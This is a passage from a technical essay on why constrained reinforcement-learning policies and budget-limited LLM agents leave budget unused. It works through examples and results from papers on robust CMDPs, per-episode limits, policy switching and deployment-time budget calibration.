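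Noise also inflates regret, because regret is measured against the highest of ten results, which is partly luck. Each AppWorld result comes from 672 runs (168 tasks, four times each), so its standard error is about 1.9 points at a success rate of 50%. Ten equally good methods with independent errors of that size would each have an average regret of about 3 points. The real effect is smaller because the methods share the same tasks, but it could still account for much of Dual's regret of 2.92 points.

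Regret doesn't measure what an agent loses by training for many budgets, because all ten methods were trained on all six budgets. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include an agent trained for a single budget. If every method scored 10 points lower at 29 steps than a policy trained only for that budget, the regret figures would be the same. In their study of clarifying questions, Rajput and Vogelstein train a separate policy for each budget, but none across budgets.

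A fair comparison would also have to account for the amount of training at each budget. The 9B model trains for 120 updates, with about a sixth of the episodes at each budget, so a fixed-budget policy trained for 120 updates would get about six times as many episodes at its own budget. Extending some runs to 200 updates improved success at many budgets, so 120 updates were not enough for the agents to reach their best, and a fixed-budget policy might do better simply because it had more training at its budget. Training the multi-budget agent for longer would show how much of its shortfall was due to too little training.

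### Whether the agents use larger budgets

The trained agents generally used more steps and tokens when they had larger budgets, especially on hard tasks. They clearly didn't always behave as if they had 10 steps, which would have made them too cautious at 29. On the harder AppWorld tasks, the 9B model's success within budget kept rising at budgets above 29 steps, which were larger than any it had trained on.

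Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual also made more API calls per step when they had fewer steps. They averaged about 1.9 calls per step with 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. The model trained on success alone made about one call per step at every budget. Part of the difference between budgets may arise because Lamb and colleagues averaged only the runs that finished within budget, and a run with few calls per step is less likely to finish within 10 steps.

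Results for API-call budgets are harder to interpret. The number of calls rose sharply with task difficulty but changed relatively little with the budget. Perhaps most tasks needed no more calls, or perhaps the agents were too cautious when calls were plentiful. Some evidence suggests that they were too cautious. Without a cutoff, agents generally completed more tasks at the budgets where they spent more, for API calls as well as for steps and tokens. Every budget used the same tasks, so differences in difficulty can't explain this pattern. Training an agent only for a budget of 29 calls would show whether further calls were worth making.

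### More practice at the tightest budgets

An agent may need more practice with tight budgets than it would get from training equally on every budget. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent called AnySearch, which answers questions using a Wikipedia search engine and has a budget of 1 to 5 searches. Once its searches run out, it can only reason and answer, so it can't exceed its budget.

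For the first 100 training steps, the budget falls from 5 to 1 in equal stages. During these steps, the agent sees a running count of its searches and is instructed to consider whether another search is worthwhile. For the remaining 400 steps, it receives only the total budget at the start, as it will after deployment. Lamb and colleagues' agents get more information, but up to five searches are much easier for an agent to count in its own transcript than thousands of tokens.

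In this second phase, training favours the budgets at which the agent is least accurate. Let the gap at budget b be the highest accuracy at any budget minus the accuracy at b. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the probability of drawing b is

P(b) = (1 − w) × gap(b)/(sum of all gaps) + w/5,

with w = 0.6. The second term gives every budget at least 12% of the episodes. Suppose the accuracies for budgets of 1 to 5 are 31%, 34%, 36.5%, 38.5% and 40%. The gaps are then 9, 6, 3.5, 1.5 and 0 points, with a sum of 20. A budget of 1 receives 0.4 × 9/20 + 0.12 = 30% of the episodes, and the others receive 24%, 19%, 15% and 12%.

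These invented accuracies reproduce the shares that Sun and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B, 50 steps into the second phase. The shares hardly changed afterwards, as we would expect if the gaps mostly reflect how hard it is to answer with one search. Even the best possible agent would be less accurate with one search than with five, so the formula keeps assigning extra practice to the tightest budget after the agent has learned all it can there. The gap between the agent and a fixed-budget policy at the same budget would be a better guide to where practice is needed, but measuring it would require training those policies first.

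The extra practice at tight budgets did not harm results at generous ones, as long as every budget kept its minimum share. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Sun and colleagues compared three values of w with the model Qwen2.5-7B:

- With w = 1, all budgets are equally likely, and accuracy was lower at tight budgets.
- With w = 0, only the gaps matter. Accuracy improved at tight budgets but fell at generous ones.
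- With w = 0.6, accuracy was highest at every budget from the tightest to the most generous.

The formula suggests that w = 0 failed because the budget with the highest accuracy has a gap of 0 and so receives almost no episodes. Its recorded accuracy comes only from episodes at that budget, so if the agent gets worse there, the record stays the same and training does not correct the decline.

### A reward for leaving budget unused

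AnySearch also receives a reward for saving searches, which could directly make it too cautious. A correct answer earns 0.5, plus a bonus of up to 0.3 that grows with the share of the budget left unused. The bonus is larger when most answers in the same group are correct and when the run used fewer searches than other correct runs.

Suppose the budget is five searches and 80% of a group's answers are correct. If the correct answer with the fewest searches used only one, it gets a reward of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.692, while a correct answer after all five gets 0.5. If the agent has a 65% chance of being right after one search, using the other four increases its expected reward only if they raise that chance above 90%. A user who cares only about accuracy within the budget would want the extra searches even if they raised the chance only to 70%.

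The bonus seems to have helped. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine two facts, Qwen3-4B answered 37.5% of questions correctly with the bonus and 34.8% without it. Dividing accuracy by Sun and colleagues' figures for correct answers per search gives an average of 1.1 searches per question with the bonus and 1.5 without, out of a budget of five. When the bonus was not reduced on hard questions, accuracy fell to 35.4%, which suggests that too strong an incentive to save searches reduces accuracy.

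Sun and colleagues also counted the questions on which stopping early could have hurt AnySearch. Out of about 12,600 questions, AnySearch got 77 wrong that the version without the bonus got right, and it had searches left on 41 of those. It got 417 right that the other version got wrong. So the bonus caused little harmful caution on this benchmark. But both versions were trained on all five budgets, and both used fewer searches on average than the number of facts the questions combine, so this comparison can't rule out that both search too little.

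AnySearch continued to improve at budgets above those it trained on, but the evidence is weak. On Bamboogle, a benchmark of only 125 questions, accuracy rose from about 40% with 5 searches to about 42% with 8, a difference of two or three answers.

Across seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B and a budget of 5, AnySearch averaged 43.1% and the best competing system averaged 40.3%. The competing systems were trained with a fixed budget or none, but they also used different rewards and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training across budgets. Training a separate AnySearch policy at each budget would isolate it. One run takes 328 GPU-hours, so five budgets would take 1,640 for each model. Avoiding that fivefold increase in compute is also the main practical reason to train one policy for all the budgets.

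### An expert for each level of effort

The Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled separate experts into Kimi K3, the model mentioned earlier, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort.

In *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on the report, Diogenes counts nine experts, each for one combination of domain and effort level. That count is consistent with three domains and three effort levels. Moonshot AI's developer documentation page *use thinking effort* lists three settings: low, high and max, with max as the default.

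Diogenes describes the last stage as "multi-teacher on-policy distillation". The final model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities an expert would have given to each next token. This helps an agent on a limited budget more than copying the experts' transcripts would in one respect. If the final model uses too much of its budget early on, it can learn what the expert would do from there, whereas the expert's own transcripts may rarely include that situation.

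Each expert is trained at only one level of effort, so training for low effort can't interfere with training for high effort. The final model can still lose some of this specialisation when it learns to imitate all the experts. Comparing it with each expert at the same effort level would measure that loss directly, but the abstract of *Kimi K3* gives results only for the final model.

Using separate experts doesn't remove caution caused by the reward. Lamb and colleagues credit Gate-Neg to Kimi K3. An expert that loses a point if it exceeds its budget by any amount has the same reason to give up near its limit as an agent trained across six budgets, and the distilled model would learn to imitate that expert.

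Effort levels are also much coarser than numerical budgets. A user with a limit of 20 API calls can choose low, high or max, but none of these settings guarantees that the agent will stay within 20. The user would have to measure how many calls the agent makes at each setting and add a cutoff.

### How token limits differ from safety limits

Limits on tokens and limits on near-collisions produce the same constrained problem, so a policy that must meet every budget without knowing which one applies performs worse for the same reason in both cases. But several practical differences make excessive caution easier to avoid with tokens.

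The only harm from overspending during training is usually extra computing time, so Gate can let a run continue past its budget, and training can then discourage the actions that led there. Trunc ends the run at the limit, so the agent never learns from what would have followed. Lamb and colleagues see Gate's lower regret as support for keeping overspent runs in training, although Trunc saves the computing time needed to generate them. A robot can safely learn this way only in a simulator.

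Software also records token use exactly, while a robot's sensors may miss a near-collision. The agent still can't predict how many tokens or steps a task will need. With 3 steps left, it may be unable to tell whether the next app will return the information it needs.

For token budgets, the size of an overspend usually matters more than whether it happened. A run that uses 1,001 tokens from a budget of 1,000 costs almost the same as one that complies, so it makes little sense to penalize it much more heavily. A large fixed penalty is easier to justify when any violation is unacceptable, as it may be for a safety limit. Agents trained with the Gate and Gate-Neg rewards overspent by comparatively small amounts when they exceeded the budget, even though neither reward depends on the size of the overspend.

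Finally, software can stop an agent before it exceeds its token budget. The operator then doesn't need a cautious agent to guarantee compliance, and can choose the training reward that gives the most success within budget. A car has no equivalent safeguard against near-collisions, and stopping it on a motorway can itself be dangerous.

Stopping a software agent can also do damage. If the cutoff comes after the agent has cancelled a customer's old booking but before it has made the new one, the customer is worse off than if the agent had never started. An agent near its limit may therefore be right to give up before the cancellation, even if it has a 40% chance of finishing. Lamb and colleagues' rewards depend only on whether the task succeeded and how much the run cost, so they don't account for the state a failed run leaves behind.

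## Caution that comes from uncertain outcomes

A policy that knows its exact budget can still leave part of it unused, because nobody knows in advance how much an action will use. The operator may want the policy to stay within budget even if the real world differs from the simulator, or to do so in every episode rather than just on average.

Suppose the three-route robot has a fixed budget of 1 near-collision a shift on average. In the simulator, the back streets cause 1 near-collision a shift and the high street 3, but real streets might cause up to 1.5 times as many. If the robot plans with the simulator's figures, it always takes the back streets and delivers 8 parcels a shift. If it must stay within budget even at 1.5 times those figures, it can take the back streets on only two shifts in three and must take the canal path on the third, so it averages 6⅔ parcels. If the simulator is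 in fact accurate, this second robot averages only ⅔ of a near-collision a shift and delivers 1⅓ fewer parcels than it could have. Dividing the budget by 1.5 would have had the same effect, so this is the same as the smallest-budget result, except that the number of near-collisions is uncertain instead of the budget.

### Two different worst cases

The standard model for this problem is the robust CMDP. It replaces the single transition model, which gives the probability of each next state, with an *uncertainty set* U of plausible models. The policy must meet the budget under every model P in U, and its score is its lowest expected reward over the set:

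maximise min_P J_R(π, P) subject to max_P J_C(π, P) ≤ b.

Engineers usually start from a *nominal* model, such as a simulator, and include every model within a chosen distance of it.

The minimum and the maximum are calculated separately and can come from different models. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) adds that the worst model changes with the policy. For example, once the robot avoids the high street, crowds there no longer affect its reward or cost.

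Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, construct a two-state example in which the worst models for reward and for the constraint are at opposite extremes. We can think of it as a robot that is either working or charging. At each working step it may try to dock with its charger, and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of charging it returns to work. It earns 1 for each working step and must accumulate a minimum amount of charging. (A minimum works like a budget with the sign reversed.) The worst model for reward has a success probability of 0.75, because charging takes time away from work. The worst model for the charging requirement has a probability of 0.25. The robust CMDP evaluates the policy's reward at 0.75 and its charging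 at 0.25, even though no charger can have both probabilities.

With a discount factor of 0.5 and a required discounted total of 0.1 charging steps, a robot that knows its docking success rate can earn a reward of 1.9, whatever the rate is. A robot that doesn't know the rate must try docking on 42% of its working steps, in case the rate is 25%. If the rate is actually 75%, 14% would be enough, but the robot still tries on 42% and earns 1.73 instead of 1.9.

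### Why a price on cost can fail

The Lagrangian method works for ordinary CMDPs because the best achievable reward is concave in the budget. In the charging example, the best guaranteed reward for a required charging total v is 3/(1 + v) − 1, which is convex in v. Whatever weight the Lagrangian puts on charging, the highest penalised score therefore goes to a robot that never docks or one that always tries to, and never to the robot that tries 42% of the time. When the required total is 0.1, the Lagrangian calculation gives a best reward of 1.755, but the true value is 1.727. Ma, Chen and colleagues illustrate this duality gap with a required total of 1, which is unattainable because no policy can guarantee more than 2/9, but their formulas also give a gap at attainable totals, such as the 0.1 used here.

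The proof by Paternain and colleagues fails here because it replaces a mixture of two policies with a single policy that takes each action in each state as often as the mixture does. That replacement depends on the transition model, so a policy that matches the mixture at a success rate of 25% doesn't match it at 75%. But a robot that decides randomly at the start of each episode whether to always try to dock, with probability 0.45, or never try meets the requirement and earns 1.755. The gap arises only because the policy must choose each action based only on the current state. Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, accepts a similar loss by considering only policies that ignore the past, because the general problem is much harder to solve.

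In this example, the gap is under 2% of the reward, while not knowing the success rate can reduce the reward by 9%. A better algorithm would recover only the smaller loss.

### An algorithm without a multiplier

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, propose RNPG (robust natural policy gradient), which needs no multiplier. It treats the objective as another cost to minimise, such as the number of undelivered parcels. Write J₀ for the worst-case value of that cost, J_C for the worst-case constrained cost and L for a large fixed constant. RNPG minimises

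max(J₀(π)/L, J_C(π) − b).

Each round works as follows:

1. Calculate J₀ and J_C for the current policy, each under its own worst model.
2. Compare J₀/L with the amount by which J_C exceeds the budget. If there are several limits, include the excess over each.
3. Change the policy to reduce whichever number is largest, with a penalty for moving far from the current policy.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the policy whose largest number was lowest.

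For the robot on uncertain streets, let J₀ be the number of parcels by which it falls short of 10, and let L be 50, the value Ganguly and colleagues use in their experiments. If the robot takes the back streets every shift, its worst-case excess is 0.5 near-collisions, which is larger than J₀/L = 2/50 = 0.04, so the algorithm reduces near-collisions. If it takes them on two shifts in three, the excess is 0 and J₀/L is larger, at about 0.07, so the algorithm increases deliveries. The two numbers are equal when the robot takes the back streets on 71% of shifts, which gives a worst-case average of 1.06 near-collisions.

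That is slightly over budget. An engineer can correct this by training for a budget of 0.9. The robot then has at most 0.97 near-collisions and delivers 6.58 parcels, slightly below the best possible 6⅔. The paper guarantees full compliance by using a margin like this and assuming that the best policy leaves at least that much of the budget unused. Without this assumption, the theory guarantees only that any excess is small.

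### The same policies in two environments

The experiments on RNPG compare it with other robust methods, so they don't measure how much reward is lost by making a policy robust. Ma, Chen and colleagues compare their robust algorithm, RRPO, with CRPO, an ordinary constrained method. CRPO reduces cost when the policy is over its limit and increases reward otherwise. RRPO does much the same with worst-case values, and also keeps the best compliant policy it has found.

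In a grid world experiment comparing CRPO and RRPO, an agent has to reach a target without leaving the grid or hitting certain blocks. Each mistake counts as 1, and the expected discounted total may not exceed 0.2. In training, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, but in the test environment it sometimes slips. CRPO learned the shortest path, which is risky when the agent slips, and RRPO learned a longer path that avoids the danger.

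When the agent cannot slip, the short path also has zero cost, so RRPO's policy is over-conservative in taking the longer one. Each ordinary step loses 0.1 reward, and two routes between the same squares differ by an even number of moves, so the detour loses at least about 0.2 reward. In the slippery grid, the longer path keeps the agent within its limit.

A second test used Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Each step at a speed above 0.06 incurred a cost of 1. Policies from both algorithms reached the goal under normal gravity, but when gravity was 20% higher, the RRPO policy had a much lower cost. The rewards and costs appear only in plots, not tables, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size.

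Some of a robust policy's caution can still come from its algorithm. On a simulated running robot, RRPO got more reward than a robust multiplier method under the same energy limit. RRPO's guarantee also allows an error that grows with the size of the uncertainty set and that longer training doesn't remove.

### Uncertainty sets that are too large

Most robust algorithms let the transition probabilities vary independently for each state and action, an assumption called *rectangularity*. The resulting set of models can include combinations that never occur. Suppose a route has two crossings, each with a 20% chance of a near-collision, or 60% during roadworks. The town has only one road crew, so the true worst case is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 expected near-collisions. A rectangular set allows roadworks at both crossings, which gives 1.2. With a budget of 1, the robust policy can't use this route on every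 shift, even though doing so would always stay within the budget.

Ganguly and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that finding a policy's worst case without such structure is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general. An engineer who knows that the same cause affects several states may still be able to test the few realistic combinations directly.

### Limits that every episode must meet

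A limit that must hold with probability 1 can rule out an action whose average cost is low. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 0 with probability 0.99 and 10 with probability 0.01. Its average cost is 0.1, well within an average limit of 1. But if the limit of 1 must hold in every episode, the policy can never take the action, because each use has a 1% chance of exceeding the limit.

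With ten opportunities per episode, the type of limit makes a large difference:

| Limit | How often the policy can take the action | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | All 10 times | 10 |
| At most a 5% chance of costing more than 1 | 5 times | 5 |
| Every episode costs at most 1 | Never | 0 |
| Every episode costs at most 10, policy tracks the cost so far | Until the first bad outcome | 9.56 |
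| Every episode costs at most 10, policy doesn't track it | Once | 1 |

The last two rows have the same budget and type of limit. A policy that observes the cost so far can continue as long as nothing has gone wrong, but one that doesn't has to allow for two bad outcomes, which would cost 20. This is why methods for per-episode limits, such as Sauté RL, include the remaining budget in the policy's input.

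When a limit must hold with probability one, making the bad outcome rarer doesn't help. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of the bad outcome still breaks a per-episode limit of 1. Tests can also miss the bad outcome. If it has a 1% chance and the policy takes the action once per episode, there is a 37% chance that 100 test episodes contain no violation. Ruling out a violation rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 episodes without a violation, and no number of episodes can prove that the rate is zero.

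### Strict limits in practice

*SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) studies the strictest case, a budget of zero, in which no episode may have any cost. For this budget alone, the average limit and the per-episode limit are the same, because costs are never negative and so can average 0 only if they are almost always 0.

They argue that CPO, the method that tries to keep every update within the limit, gets stuck under this rule. It first reduces cost without regard to reward, which can leave a robot that barely moves. Getting better at the task from there usually requires accepting some cost for a while, which CPO doesn't allow. In multiplier methods, the multiplier can rise but never fall, as in the earlier coding study with a budget of 0.

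SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available in one step, and uses the rest of the step to improve reward. Setting β = 1 gives CPO. Kanwar and colleagues used β = 0.75 and compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods, all with a cost limit of 0. Each cell below gives the *safe reward*, which counts any episode with a violation as 0, and then the share of episodes without a violation, averaged over five training runs:

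| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5; 99% | 0.96; 99% | 11; 81% |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48; 98% | −3.8; 99% | 1.3; 33% |
| Hopper Velocity | 860; 100% | 880; 100% | 72; 60% |
| Point Goal | 1.6; 68% | −1.3; 86% | 0.09; 79% |
| Car Goal | 1.4; 66% | −0.73; 82% | 0.23; 75% |

Car Circle provides the clearest evidence of unnecessary caution. CPO and SB-TRPO avoided violations equally often, but SB-TRPO earned nearly eight times as much reward, so the strict limit doesn't explain CPO's low reward. Swimmer Velocity shows a similar pattern, though SB-TRPO's results varied a lot between runs. On Hopper Velocity, CPO was no more cautious than necessary.

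The results on the two Goal tasks don't support the same conclusion. SB-TRPO earned more reward there but violated the constraint in about a third of its episodes, far above a limit of zero. The researchers also chose β after a small search, while the other methods used default settings. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

### Changing one requirement at a time

To find out why a policy is cautious, an engineer can retrain it with a larger budget, a smaller uncertainty set or a more lenient type of limit, changing only one of these at a time. The training algorithm, amount of training and test environment should stay the same.

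Suppose the policy can take the rare-cost action at most once per episode, and the chance of the bad outcome could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2. The original requirement is that the cost must be at most 1 in every episode, under every model.

| Change | Best reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Budget raised to 10 | 1 |
| Chance of the bad outcome known to be 0.01 | 0 |
| Limit applies to the average | 0.5 |
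| Limit applies to the average and the chance is known | 1 |

In the fourth row, the action's average cost could be as high as 2, so the policy can take it in only half of the episodes. The last row shows that the policy loses 0.5 to uncertainty about the chance once the limit applies to the average. The third row doesn't show this loss because the per-episode limit hides it. It's therefore worth running the test in the other direction too, starting from the most lenient requirements and tightening one at a time.

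Kanwar and colleagues also trained four of the other methods with an average limit of 15. On Car Circle, CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3, while its share of episodes without a violation fell from 99% to 54%. For C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, the safe reward rose from 0.54 to 11. These gains are large, although the paper's summary calls the improvement on easier tasks insubstantial. Moving from 0 to an average of 15 changes both the budget and the type of limit, so a third set of policies, trained to keep every episode at or below 15, would be needed to separate the two effects.

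### When the operator wants this caution

An operator may reply that a robust or per-episode policy is behaving correctly. Kanwar and colleagues argue that when any violation is catastrophic, no positive number of violations is acceptable, so a positive budget is a training setting mistaken for a safety requirement. By the definition used here, a policy isn't over-conservative if every policy that earns more reward breaks the limit the operator actually wants.

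The reply is persuasive only if the uncertainty set and the type of limit match what the operator actually cares about. For the robot on uncertain streets, the robust policy delivers 1⅓ fewer parcels on every shift. In return, if the streets are as busy as feared, it keeps the robot from exceeding its budget by an average of half a near-collision. If the chance of that is 10%, the robust policy is worthwhile only if each near-collision over budget is at least as bad as losing about 27 parcels. An operator who thinks a near-collision is worse than that should keep the robust policy, even though it will probably leave a third of its budget unused.

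The type of limit needs the same check. Kanwar and colleagues give a drone's battery as an example of a limit that only needs to hold on average. That is reasonable if the drone can land safely and wait to be collected. Otherwise every flight has to stay within the limit, just as the electric car must reach its charging station on every trip.

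## Setting one budget at deployment

An operator with a trained system and one known budget may not need to train anything else. The operator can enter that budget, enter a different number, or switch between or mix existing policies. The right choice depends on how the engineers trained the system and on whether the limit applies to the average across episodes or to every episode.

### Entering the budget

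With a budget-conditioned policy, the operator enters the budget at the start of the episode, and the software subtracts each cost as it occurs. The budget has to be measured the same way as in training. A policy trained on discounted costs needs the budget converted, as Brahmanage and Kumar's program does at every step, and a policy trained with a budget in steps can't use a limit on tokens. If the budget is outside the range used in training, only tests can show whether the policy responds sensibly.

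Giving an unconditioned policy a budget doesn't change its behavior, because the budget isn't used in choosing actions. A cutoff can stop the policy earlier, but a larger budget won't make it use more. This is easy to miss with language models, because any model's prompt can include a budget, whether or not it affects what the model does. When Lamb and colleagues trained a model on success alone, it hardly responded to the budget in its prompt. An engineer can check for this by running the policy on the same hard tasks with the smallest and largest budgets. If it uses nearly the same amount of the budgeted resource in both cases, it is unconditioned in practice.

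Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, prove a related result for robots that move from a simulator to the real world. Suppose that in the same situation, action 1 is better than action 2 by at least δ in one environment, and action 2 is better by at least δ in another. A policy that can't tell the environments apart loses at least δ/2 in one of them, however much data it trains on. Choosing each action half the time loses at least δ/2 in both environments, and any other split loses more in one of them.

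Their remedy is a network that estimates the environment from the robot's recent experience. This can work for a slippery floor, because the floor affects how the robot moves. A budget doesn't affect how the world responds to the robot, so the robot can't work it out from experience and somebody has to enter it.

### Switching policies at every step

An operator may have several policies that balance reward and cost differently. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train such a set from recorded data and choose among its members at every step. One of their examples is a crop-spraying drone that must cover as much of a field as its battery allows. Their method, CAPS, trains as follows:

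1. Learn two estimates from the records. Qʳ(s, a) is the future reward after action a if the system then maximises reward, and Qᶜ(s, a) is the future cost if it then minimises cost.
2. Train one policy to maximise reward and one to minimise cost. Optionally, train others to maximise Qʳ − λQᶜ for different prices λ.
3. Let all the policies share most of one network, with a separate output layer for each.

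At deployment, CAPS repeats these steps in every state:

1. Ask each policy for an action.
2. Add the cost so far to each action's Qᶜ, and discard the action if the sum exceeds the budget.
3. Take the remaining action with the highest Qʳ.
4. If no action remains, take the one with the lowest Qᶜ.

CAPS uses the budget only to discard actions, so the operator can change it without retraining. When no action fits the budget, CAPS takes the least costly one and continues. An operator who would rather end the episode needs a separate cutoff.

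The three-route robot shows how this rule can lose reward even with perfect predictions. Its budget is 1 near-collision, and it can change route every hour of an eight-hour shift. If parcels and near-collisions build up evenly, an hour on the high street adds 1.25 parcels and 0.375 near-collisions, while an hour on the canal path adds 0.5 parcels and no near-collisions. With only a reward-maximising and a cost-minimising policy, CAPS chooses:

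| Hour | Near-collisions so far | Predicted total if it takes the high street now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.375 | High street |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.75 | High street |
| 3 to 8 | 0.75 | 1.125 | Canal path |

The robot delivers 5.5 parcels and leaves a quarter of its budget unused. It could deliver 8 by taking the back streets all day. Adding a policy trained with λ = 2, which proposes the back streets, raises the total to 6.5 parcels and uses the whole budget. The remaining shortfall comes from how CAPS chooses actions rather than from caution. CAPS picks the action with the highest predicted reward, not the one with the best return per unit of cost, so it still spends most of the budget on the high street in the first two hours.

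Random outcomes can have the opposite effect. Like BCRL's ordinary update, CAPS subtracts only the costs that have occurred, so it would also exceed the average limit in the parade example.

Chemingui and colleagues bound this kind of excess. Let ε be the largest difference in least achievable future cost between states that could follow the same action, and let T be the number of steps. If the cost estimates are exact and the budget is achievable, the expected total cost is at most the budget plus Tε. Under the same conditions, an engineer can keep the expected total cost within a true limit by entering that limit minus Tε as the budget. With a limit of 25, 1,000 steps and ε = 0.01, the engineer would enter 15. This is probably much too cautious, because the bound allows for the worst difference at every step.

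### How well CAPS kept to its budgets

The researchers tested CAPS on 38 simulated tasks with two underlying learning algorithms, IQL and SAC+BC. Averaged over three cost limits, CAPS met the limit on 34 tasks with IQL and 30 with SAC+BC. CDT, a sequence model that receives the target cost as an input, met it on 19. Averaging over limits can hide overspending at the strictest one, so an operator with a single budget should look at the number of tasks that complied at each limit:

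| Limit on Safety-Gymnasium tasks / other tasks | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 / 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 40 / 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 80 / 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

Both versions of CAPS exceeded the strictest limits on more than half of the tasks. Chemingui and colleagues point out that the benchmark's designers had higher limits in mind. The shared network may also contribute. In one car-driving task, it made the SAC+BC cost-minimising policy less cautious. The policy's reward rose from about −0.1 to 0.33, but its cost rose from almost 0 to about 20, so falling back on it can't keep the car within a limit of 10.

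CAPS was too cautious on some tasks. On PointGoal1, a navigation task, it earned a reward of 0.47 with IQL and used 53% of the budget, while with SAC+BC it earned 0.17 and used 11%. CPQ, which trains a separate policy for each limit, earned 0.57 and used 66%, so a policy could earn more by using more of the budget and still meet the limit. But training with a fixed budget did not prevent caution on every task. By the same averages, CPQ met the limit on 20 of the 38 tasks, and on 14 of those its reward was close to zero or negative.

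Errors in predicted cost can also make CAPS too cautious. In one variant, the researchers estimated each policy's future reward and cost separately instead of reusing Qʳ and Qᶜ. The new cost estimates often exceeded the budget, so the system kept falling back on the least costly action and earned little reward. Replacing only the reward estimates did not have this effect. Reward estimates only have to rank the actions correctly, whereas cost estimates have to be accurate enough to compare with the budget. The researchers suspect estimation errors, but the variant also compares a different cost with the budget. It uses the cost of following the reward-maximising policy to the end of the episode, while Qᶜ estimates the cost if the system switches to minimising cost after one step.

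### Mixing two policies

If one policy has an average cost below the budget and another has an average cost above it, the operator can mix them to use the budget exactly. With average costs c₁ < b < c₂, the operator should run the costlier policy in a share

(b − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁)

of episodes. For policies that cost 10 and 30 and a budget of 25, the share is 75%. The average reward is then 75% of the costlier policy's reward plus 25% of the cheaper one's.

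The draw has to happen once, at the start of the episode. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) defines a mixture this way, and the averages combine so simply because there is only one draw. A robot that draws again at every junction might set off for the north bridge, turn back towards the south bridge and reach neither. Its reward and cost could be quite different from those of either policy.

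Mixing guarantees the limit only on average, since three episodes in four in this example still cost about 30. But a mixture can also meet a limit on the chance of overspending, because that chance is an average over episodes. If one policy overspends in 2% of episodes and the other in 20%, the operator can keep the overall rate at 5% by using the second policy in one episode in six.

*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov et al., 2026) applies mixing to language models that reason for too long. Its method, BELT, trains a small network once to predict things such as whether the model's current answer is correct and whether a correct answer will be available later. It then fits a simple stopping rule for each penalty per token. At a penalty of 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens are worth generating only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least one percentage point.

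On five unfamiliar mathematics benchmarks, BELT generated 41% fewer tokens with one model and 51% fewer with another, without lowering average accuracy. Ni and colleagues interpolate between the two nearest stopping rules to compare methods at exactly 50% savings. An operator with a budget for average tokens per question could do the same, but enforcing a hard limit on each question would still require a cutoff.

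### Adjusting the number

If a policy uses much less than the budget it is given, the operator can enter a larger one, as long as measured costs stay within the true limit.

In an invented example, the true limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. An engineer runs 100 episodes at each of four nominal budgets, and the standard deviation of the cost per episode is 10 at every budget. The standard error of each average is therefore 10/√100 = 1.

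| Nominal budget | Average cost | Upper bound, allowing for four comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 16.3 |
| 25 | 17 | 19.3 |
| 30 | 22 | 24.3 |
| 35 | 27 | 29.3 |

Entering the true limit as the nominal budget leaves about 8 units unused. The engineer can try larger numbers, but testing four nominal budgets gives four chances for one to pass by luck. To allow for this, the engineer divides a 5% error rate by four, which gives 1.25% for each budget, or a margin of about 2.3 standard errors. The largest nominal budget whose average plus this margin stays below 25 is 30. An average of 23 fails this test, but it would have passed if only one budget had been tested, because the margin would have been about 1.7 standard errors.

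The engineer should then run fresh episodes at a budget of 30, because the original 100 helped to select it. Only one comparison remains, so the policy passes if its new average is at most about 23.3. A good policy with a true average of 22 has a 9% chance of failing with 100 fresh episodes, and less than a 1% chance with 200. If the policy fails, the engineer should return to 25 rather than repeat the test until the policy passes.

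A larger nominal budget is worthwhile only if it increases reward, so the engineer should measure reward in the same episodes. Mixing in the policy at 35 would add little, because with the bounds in the table the operator could use it in at most one episode in seven, which would raise the average cost by only 0.7.

All of this assumes that the limit applies to the average cost. If costs roughly follow a bell curve, about 38% of episodes will cost more than 25 at a nominal budget of 30, and about 14% will at a nominal budget of 20. An operator who can tolerate exceeding 25 in only 10% of episodes needs a nominal budget below 20, even though the average cost at 20 is only 14.

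*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also keeps calibration separate from testing. It studies agents that work for hours on research and engineering tasks. At each checkpoint, a rule outside the agent predicts how much the score would improve in the next interval and over the remaining time. The agent continues if either gain is large enough to justify the computation. The researchers used other models' runs to set the gain required per unit of computation, then held it fixed. When they replayed recorded runs, the rule cut running time by about a third and lowered scores by 2.4% on one benchmark and 3.3% on another.

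Their data also suggest that an agent may have little left to gain when it stops early. The average share of models that improved on a task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last.

### When the constraint itself is new
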